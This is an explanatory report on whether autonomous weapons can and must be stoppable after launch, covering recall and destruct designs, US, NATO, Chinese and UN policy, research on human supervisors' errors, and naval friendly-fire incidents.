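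US engineers could destroy a nuclear missile in flight if it went off course during a test, but operational missiles had no such mechanism. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* recounts the objections of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles. Its commander, General Thomas Power, argued that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would give people with inside knowledge a way to turn the weapons into duds. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, the command also feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in mid-flight.

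In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) argued that engineers could solve this problem. He pointed out that a 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident, yet the US government had deployed nothing that could do so in flight.

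In his design, radars or satellites detect the launch and alert a control centre. If the people with launch authority decide to abort, satellites relay a secret code that makes the missile blow itself up. The centre also tells the threatened country where to look, because a country that is only told the warhead is disarmed may not believe it and may fire back. An intercontinental missile would give leaders about 20 more minutes to decide, which is 60 times as long as the ship has against the faster missile.

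Frankel took the danger of forgery seriously and proposed several defences:

- The code is a random number of 32 binary digits, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. The missile accepts only a limited number of attempts. Even with 100 tries, an enemy's chance of guessing correctly is about one in 43 million.
- The centre and the missile change the code regularly, and encrypt each new one with a random key that both already hold. Anyone who intercepts the transmission learns nothing useful.
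- Different sites store different codes, or parts of the same code, so a single spy can't steal them all.
- A separate "disable code" permanently switches off the missile's destruct mechanism once leaders have made an irrevocable decision to attack. After that, even a stolen destruct code is useless.

Frankel included the disable code because no safeguard against spying is perfect. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, had told him a president would want to hear there was "no risk". But the disable code also removes the chance to correct a mistaken decision. Frankel therefore excluded launches made on a warning of attack, because those are the most likely to rest on a false alarm.

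Retired submarine commanders also feared that the added complexity would make the missiles less reliable. Another objection was that a president might launch missiles as a threat, expecting to destroy them before they landed. Frankel considered this unrealistic. The temptation seems more plausible with a loitering munition, since a commander who is unsure about a target may launch anyway and count on aborting later. If jamming then cuts the link, the commander can't abort the attack.

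Frankel's codes protect well against forged commands, but not against jamming. Jamming mattered less for an accidental nuclear launch, because the threatened country would want the destruct command to get through. In a battle, the enemy may be jamming every frequency for other reasons, and could block an abort command without knowing that anyone had sent one.

Designers of autonomous weapons can choose what a weapon does when it receives no signal. Jamming can cause wrong attacks if the weapon attacks unless ordered to stop, but it can prevent right ones if the weapon attacks only while it keeps receiving permission. No code can remove that choice, because a jammed receiver gets neither the order to stop nor the permission to attack.

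Battlefield weapons also fall into enemy hands more often than nuclear missiles do. Some of the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and experts could read the unencrypted data on a module they recovered. If every munition used the same abort code, one dud could let the enemy stop all the others. Each weapon therefore needs its own code. A reusable weapon also needs a new code for every command, because an enemy could otherwise record a genuine order and send it again.

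An override channel that can also redirect the weapon or order an attack is much more dangerous in enemy hands than one that can only stop it. Defense One points out that an enemy who hacks a remotely piloted aircraft must copy its controls to fly it, but an enemy who hacks an autonomous weapon need only change its high-level orders. A weapon could keep a simple receiver for stop commands, separate from the computer that chooses targets. This receiver would transmit nothing, and an enemy who stole its code could prevent an attack but not order one.

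## Do governments require that autonomous weapons can be stopped?

No treaty in force requires every autonomous weapon to have a stop command. The United States gives designers an incentive to build one into certain defensive weapons, but its policy doesn't require one in every autonomous weapon. At UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, governments disagreed over whether people must be able to act on their judgement while a weapon is operating, or whether they may make all their judgements before launch. In November they gave experts two more years to write rules.

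### What the Pentagon directive requires

The Department of Defense directive has no general rule that a person must be able to stop an autonomous weapon, though it has narrower provisions on stopping. It mainly requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have stressed that what counts as "appropriate" is meant to vary by weapon and mission.

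The rule requires a weapon to end an attack or consult an operator if it can't finish within the intended time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints. Those constraints could include a commander's limit on the number of civilians near a target, if the weapon can measure it. The rule works even if nobody is watching, but it doesn't stop a munition that is within all its limits and diving on the wrong vehicle.

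The directive also requires the controls to give trained operators clear procedures for switching system functions on and off, feedback on the system's status, and a clear indication of which actions are theirs and which the weapon will carry out. The Patriot control labelled "ready", which could launch a missile by itself, would probably not meet these requirements today. But the directive sets no deadline for deactivation to take effect, and this provision doesn't require that deactivation be possible after launch.

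For weapons that use AI, the directive adds the Pentagon's 2020 principles on AI ethics. The "governable" principle requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This comes closest to a duty to build an off switch. But it doesn't apply to the many autonomous weapons that run on simple rules, and it doesn't specify whether a person or the software must be able to switch the weapon off. It also covers only unintended behaviour, so it wouldn't apply to the munition that found a tank among refugees, which was doing what its makers intended.

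The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) interprets the directive more strongly, as requiring in practice that commanders and operators remain able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. That may describe how the Pentagon hopes to use these weapons, but the directive's approval rules show that it doesn't require that much.

### A faster route for weapons that someone can stop

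An autonomous weapon can be easier to get approved if it is operator-supervised, meaning that its operators must be able to end attacks in time even if it malfunctions. Normally, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces can field it. An operator-supervised weapon can skip this review if it attacks only equipment, not people, and defends a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. The exemption also covers operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

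The exemption can cover a gun like the Phalanx but not a loitering munition like the Harpy. The officials could still approve the Harpy under the directive, and the AI principles wouldn't apply to it if it ran on simple rules.

The exemption covers the situations in which supervisors have the least time. When several missiles arrive together, one supervisor may have time to check only a few. The definition requires that operators can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it sets no minimum time for doing so and no threshold for unacceptable damage. A weapon could therefore count as operator-supervised even if a ship's crew couldn't review most of its shots.

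The 2012 version of the directive also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. It did not require that an attack could be stopped once it had begun. A drone that lost its link while diving on a truck its pilot had confirmed could therefore finish the attack and still comply, even though the pilot could no longer abort it.

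An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets with or without a link to its operator, so the general rule on limits matters more. Under this rule, a weapon without a link can continue its attack until it exceeds its limits. It must then end the attack, because it can't get further input from an operator.

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.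 He also wrote that the existing directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination", but its rules do not guarantee this for every weapon.

### NATO's principle and China's list

NATO's first AI strategy, from 2021, contains a principle of "governability" that closely follows the Pentagon's. Users must be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system when it shows unintended behaviour. The words "such as" allow other steps, so restricting a faulty drone to surveillance might be enough. Like the American principle, its main weakness is that it covers only systems that behave unexpectedly. It is also a policy commitment, not a law.

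China took a different approach in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The paper gives unacceptable weapons five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They carry out their whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

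Acceptable weapons, by contrast, always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

The paper presents the five items as characteristics of a single kind of weapon, not as five separate grounds for a ban. On that reading, a munition without a recall link is unacceptable only if it also kills indiscriminately and keeps changing itself. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would add very little. A munition that nobody can recall but that attacks only radars would fit neither category, because people can't suspend it, as an acceptable weapon requires, and it lacks most of the characteristics of an unacceptable one.

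### What "and/or" would permit

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

As of December 2025, the draft text of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) stated that human judgement and control, suited to the context, "is needed" to keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful. It listed measures that states "should" take, including ensuring that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

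A state could therefore choose a stop command, an automatic mechanism or both. Suppose a munition with no communications link searches a road for 40 minutes and then disarms itself. It would satisfy this measure even if, at minute 33, it attacked a tank surrounded by refugees and nobody could stop it. The timer limits how long a runaway failure can last, but it can't respond to information that only people have.

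One reason to allow the choice is that a weapon deep under water often can't receive a command. Another is that any receiver gives an enemy something to attack. Older law also relies on automatic mechanisms. A 1907 Hague convention on naval mines permits drifting contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. But a loitering munition searches for targets, so an hour of its flight can expose many more people to attack than an hour of a mine drifting until a ship hits it.

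The draft didn't define "timely" either. Ten seconds may be too slow for a ship's gun that has started firing at the wrong aircraft, while ten minutes may be quick enough for a munition still crossing open sea.

Other measures on the list reduced the need to stop a weapon. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and to ensure that a weapon couldn't significantly change its mission without human intervention. The December draft also restricted attacks to military objects. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC complained that the group had since removed a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Such a restriction partly makes up for the lack of a recall link, because these targets rarely become civilian objects.

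The draft still included deactivation when the group met for its last session. In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the components of human control.

### Must people be able to act on their judgement after launch?

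That week, the chair proposed a compromise on the paragraph about human control. It would replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement", and add that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine, from the effects they anticipate, that using the weapon will comply with IHL. An automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that delegations disagreed about both changes.

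The change in word order matters because "human" applies to both nouns in the original phrase but only to "judgement" in the new one. Pakistan's delegate objected that the new text could suggest that a machine might control itself. In reality, people set the area and duration and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Britain supported the new order because human mechanisms are only part of how a state controls its forces and weapons. Israel supported it because the old phrase might imply that someone must control the weapon continuously while it operates.

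The second change mattered more for overrides. Norway's delegate read the chair's text as suggesting that a judgement before activation is enough. Norway argued that this can be true but isn't always, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Norway backed Ireland's proposal that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, and wanted to add that this includes cases in which changing circumstances require a reassessment.

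The main proposals would treat the munition with no link differently.

| Proposal | What people must do | Could a commander send the munition on a 40-minute search? |
|---|---|---|
| The chair's compromise | Determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL | Yes, if the commander makes that judgement before launch |
| Ireland's text with Norway's addition | Make the necessary judgements and keep the capacity to act on them during the operation | Probably not where the situation could change enough to require a new judgement |
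| Israel's text | Exercise control, directly or indirectly, so that the use complies with IHL | Yes, if the use is lawful, and the text requires no separate human determination |

Singapore's delegate thought Ireland's proposal was impossible to carry out because it seemed to require constant human control. That would contradict the idea of autonomy, and in air defence threats arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. Singapore also pointed out that the legal test for attackers is what they could expect beforehand, not perfect prediction.

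The objection is sound for a single shot at a fast missile, as the time budget showed. But an air defence crew can still act on its judgement by taking the gun out of automatic mode when an airliner enters the area, or by stopping it after the first wrong attack. Norway's delegate replied along these lines, saying that the wording did not require constant direct control, only that people be able to apply the result of a judgement to the weapon at the point where the law requires that judgement.

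That reply answers Singapore but does not settle the hardest case, a loitering munition on a long search. A government could argue that a judgement before launch is enough for such a weapon, as it is for an artillery shell, and Norway's sentence would then require nothing after launch. Delegations would again be arguing about what Article 57 requires during the search. Norway's wording would still help, because the government would have to explain why no new judgement could become necessary during the flight, whereas under the chair's wording it could simply rely on its judgement before launch.

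### Care and capacity

Pakistan's delegate argued against relying on a judgement made before launch. Under the chair's wording, the delegate said, a state could meet the whole requirement by predicting in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards. The prediction would then replace control instead of guiding it. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. A commander may take every reasonable care with a munition and still be unable to stop it.

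At the March session, according to the Lieber Institute, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards could handicap American forces against enemies who ignore them, and that commanders remain responsible in any case. A defensive system against drones may need less moment-to-moment human input than a loitering munition in a city, so a single standard could fit one of them badly.

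These are good arguments against requiring constant supervision of every weapon. They are weaker against requiring that people be able to stop a weapon, and that requirement could also vary by weapon. For example, a rule could require a stop command for munitions that search near towns for more than a few minutes, but exempt those that defend ships. The gap between the United States and Pakistan may have narrowed by September. Pakistan's delegate recalled a US proposal that people should "give effect" to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. The two governments still differed over what "give effect" required.

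Israel wanted a looser text. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. Israel therefore opposed even the chair's requirement that people determine whether a use will be lawful, because the requirement could imply a separate determination for each use. It wanted the text to specify the legal result and leave the process to states. A state would get that result if it anticipated every relevant change, but nobody had anticipated the refugees on the road. Under Israel's text, nobody would have a reason to include a way to respond to such a change.

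The ICRC's delegate took a position between these two, saying that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A stop command is one way to do this, and limits on area, time and targets are others. This explains why a missile doesn't need to be recallable. But a state can't choose whichever means it finds convenient, because the ICRC insisted that all the listed measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. It noted that some measures were worded to require only that a user be able to do certain things, not that the user do them every time.

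Canada and Israel rejected that reading and saw the list as a set of tools that a state could choose from according to circumstances. To resolve the disagreement, the chair proposed an introductory sentence, which Norway's delegate approvingly described as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred mandatory language but was willing to accept the chair's sentence.

Delegates also argued about whether to limit the number of attacks a weapon may make. The chair had dropped this limit from the list because the broader term "scale of operation" covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway's delegate said that requiring someone to renew the weapon's authorisation after a set number of attacks was a very practical way to keep its results in line with the commander's intentions. This is the same safeguard as the harbour gun's stop after three attacks,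 so dropping it from the list was a real loss.

### What the group adopted in September

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he treated the paragraphs on human control as a single package and moved their negotiation to an informal session that night. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day.

The UN's disarmament office lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, after drafts of 7 July and 3 September (UNODA, 2026). Delegations kept changing the text until the end, so the drafts' clauses on deactivation may not match the adopted wording.

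The adopted definition is broad. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering weapons and components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without intervention by a person operating the system. The definition depends on what the system can do, so on its face, adding a stop button doesn't exclude a weapon. Neither does a crew's choice to approve each attack, if the weapon could also attack without them. This avoids labels that change with the mode a crew selects.

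The rule on human involvement is less clear. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, the chair described a requirement of control and human judgement, an explanation of how people exercise them, and a set of related measures. Just before the adoption, according to the UN transcript, Türkiye had said that these terms create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Ireland and Norway had made the second point about their own proposal. The first point allows Türkiye to treat the text as adding no duty to build a stop function.

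Supporters of stricter rules were disappointed. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, concluded that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but weakened the control over them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but gave governments enough to start negotiating a treaty.

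The report is not a treaty. The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, endorse the report's elements and decide how the work should continue. Austria wanted that conference to order negotiations on a new protocol. Russia's delegate said human control was important for complying with the law, but saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

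### What governments agreed in November

At the Review Conference on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. The conference therefore created no duty to make autonomous weapons stoppable, although the experts' text could include one.

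Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

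The two phrases could have different consequences for a weapon in flight. A commander who orders the launch of a loitering munition has been involved in the decision, even if nobody can call the munition back. "Always under human control" suggests that people can still control the weapon after launch. That would fit China's 2022 paper, which says people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. But neither government has explained how its phrase applies to a munition that has lost its communications link.

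## Do human supervisors intervene when they should, and only then?

A rule that people must be able to stop an autonomous weapon protects civilians only if supervisors use that ability well. They can err by letting a wrong attack go ahead (a miss) or by stopping a right one (a false alarm). Experiments and accidents suggest that people often make both mistakes, though some make far fewer than others. Little of this evidence comes from people supervising autonomous weapons in combat.

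An assessment of supervisors has to count both misses (wrong attacks they allow) and false alarms (right attacks they stop), because a supervisor can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Vetoing every attack, for example, eliminates misses but also stops every right attack. Suppose a weapon begins 100 attacks, ten of them wrong, and its supervisor stops eight of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones. The miss rate is two in ten, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is nine in 90, or 10%. Nine of the 17 interventions were still mistakes, because the weapon began so many more right attacks than wrong ones.

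### Why people who only watch miss errors

People are poor at watching for rare events. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about one in six of these jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

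Someone can also keep looking at a screen but lose track of what it means. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people navigating a car in an experiment a computer adviser that later failed. People who had left the decisions entirely to the computer were slower to decide after it failed. They had noticed about as much as people who worked without the computer, but understood less of what they noticed. A weapon's supervisor might likewise see every symbol on the display without realising that one represents a friendly jet returning to base.

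Automation bias adds to both problems. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. When a weapon attacks unless someone stops it, the supervisor can make an error of omission by doing nothing.

Supervisors can make more errors when the software improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose an upgrade reduces a weapon's wrong attacks from ten in 1,000 to two, but its supervisor, who used to catch 80% of them, now catches only 30%. The software makes a fifth as many wrong attacks as before, but the number that get past the supervisor falls by less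 than a third, from 2 in 1,000 to 1.4.

### How easily a machine changes a person's mind

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when a robot disagrees with them in a simulated drone war. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 650 milliseconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, got the robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

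The robot's opinions were random, although the participants didn't know this. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in the second, run online, did so 67.3% of the time. In the rounds with disagreement, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. People changed their answer 65.1% of the time even when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box.

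Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants might have inferred that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That would have been hard in 12 rounds. A person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with an equally good robot in about five of the 12 rounds (40%) if their mistakes were independent, compared with six for the random robot. Nobody told the participants who had been right, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, so accepting its advice was not obviously foolish. The experiments show that random advice from a machine can strongly influence people, but not that people will ignore clear evidence that the machine is unreliable.

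Some of the results are more encouraging. Participants were less likely to change their answer if it had been right, and less likely to change it if they had first identified civilians rather than enemies. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to give a first answer. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the first answer, so it can't be compared directly with Holbrook's.

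People with a middling familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 29%, compared with 19% for people with the least familiarity and 22% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Some of the advice was right, so switching less often isn't necessarily better. But among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew most about AI also made better switches. Nearly 70% of their switches between right and wrong answers were corrections, compared with about 50% for those who knew least.

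Soldiers may judge an AI's advice better than the public does. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets also switched more often when the AI had been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when testing was still going on (4.6%), while the public's rate barely changed.

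It is unclear how much of this difference comes from military training. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right during practice compared with 52% for the public, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. They also surveyed the cadets three years later than the public, in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

Advice can affect moral decisions as well as identification. Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, had military cadets play drone operators who weighed an attack on enemies against the risk to bystanders. Aggressive and cautious AIs both influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible when working with either. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, participants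 often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. These self-reports offer limited reassurance, because people can be influenced by advice without noticing or admitting it.

### When people wrongly overrule a machine

There is much less evidence on how often people reject a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues report that this happened in about 45% of rounds among both cadets and the public, but the figure is probably much too high. The number of rounds they analysed matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that they included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People who were right from the start, and had no reason to change their answer, would then have been counted as rejecting the advice.

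In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, though the difference was fairly small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

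If that pattern holds for weapons, adding a supervisor to software that already identifies targets better than people do would tend to make identification worse. But supervisors can cause these losses by following wrong advice as well as by rejecting right advice, so the losses don't measure false alarms alone. An average over many routine decisions is also a poor measure of a supervisor's value in stopping a rare runaway failure.

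The best evidence on overrides comes from courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicts each defendant's risk and recommends a decision, which the judge can overrule. The data come from one American city and begin in October 2016 (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*).

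Such a study is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. They also found that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Petrov similarly had facts that the Soviet warning system did not use.

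An armed force would face the same difficulty in judging its supervisors. If an operator calls off an attack on a truck and the truck drives away, the force may never find out whether it was carrying soldiers or vegetables. Wrong attacks are more likely to leave evidence. Operators may therefore learn a lot from inquiries about attacks they should have stopped, but very little about attacks they were wrong to stop. Air defence is an exception, because an attacker that a supervisor wrongly spares may hit the ship.

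Pressure on decision-makers doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants changed little, and the judges soon went back to their usual decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For instance, a decision that follows the recommendation may be easier to defend if the case goes wrong.

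A supervisor may be blamed less for letting a weapon attack than for stopping it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment about a drone strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while artificial agents received similar blame either way. An operator who expects this reaction has a reason not to intervene, even when the evidence favours stopping the attack.

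### How closely the tests resemble supervising a weapon

| Evidence | Time to decide | Feedback on decisions | Preparation | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | No limit | None | A short introduction | Simulated |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | In practice rounds only | Five practice rounds | Hypothetical |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same | The same | The same, plus military education | Hypothetical |
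| Angelova and colleagues | A court hearing | Incomplete, because outcomes are visible only after release | Professional experience | Real |

The laboratory experiments also differed from a supervisor's usual task because every participant had to give an answer, so nobody could fail by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure errors of omission, which are the main danger with a weapon that attacks unless someone vetoes it. These errors could be more common than following bad advice, because nothing on the screen prompts the supervisor to decide.

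Training and experience could make real operators better than these participants. Professional experience alone doesn't guarantee this, as most of the judges show. But a judge predicts what a person will do over weeks or months, while a weapon's supervisor often has to recognise an object that is already there. Software that is better than people at one of these tasks may be worse at the other.

None of the experiments included an enemy. An enemy who knows that supervisors usually accept the software's identifications can concentrate on fooling the software. If supervisors are quick to distrust it, the enemy can instead try to make a correct identification look wrong. Laboratory error rates may therefore change once an enemy has a reason to exploit these tendencies.

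### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The pilots did not answer the crew's radio warnings, and the captain gave the order to fire about seven minutes after take-off.

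Data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, contradicted that belief by showing that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis supplied this evidence, but the crew made the identification, so Kahn and colleagues overstate the case when they write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected this. The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. After an early report of an F-14, crew members interpreted what they saw to fit that report.

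The design of the ship's displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the plane was climbing. An upward arrow beside the plane's symbol would have shown the captain this at a glance.

The Vincennes crew would have done better to rely more on their system's data, and the Patriot crews of 2003 to rely less on their system's classifications. A general instruction either to trust or to distrust the machine would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

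### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier and its escorts. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

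The ship's captain decided to shoot, so this was not an autonomous attack. His crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Two systems should have prevented this: the ship's "friend or foe" system (IFF) and Link 16, a data link through which American ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, and The War Zone reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF system wasn't working.

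Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working properly. A crew with that false belief will give too much weight to a missing reply. Suppose a working IFF system gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets and never from a missile. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly jet to give no reply. If the system misses half of the replies, a missile is only about twice as likely to give none, and a crew should want much more evidence before firing.

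The crew had other reasons for caution. The jets were returning from a mission, but people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. It had also reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter landing and restored it only shortly before firing. The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had lost track of the situation and his team couldn't help him understand it again.

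The carrier group was then slow to intervene. The group's military lawyer was among the first to notice a problem, after seeing friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire or break off the attack for almost five minutes, and other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The ship fired the two missiles about a minute apart, so even a prompt order could probably have stopped only the second.

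### Misidentified aircraft in the 2026 war with Iran

American and allied forces have misidentified aircraft at least twice during the war that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March. All six crew members survived. The statement suggested that a missile battery on the ground was responsible, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet.

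An Iranian attack may have contributed to the confusion. In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots told state television that they had flown two F-5 jets into Kuwait to attack an American base, and that this had caused the mistake (Binnie 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). Iran has an obvious reason to take credit, so their account needs support from other evidence. It is plausible, though, because an intruder makes it riskier for defenders to assume an unfamiliar aircraft is friendly.

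On 4 December, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding is that "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft brought the jet down (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening ships and American forces in the area. The investigation is continuing.

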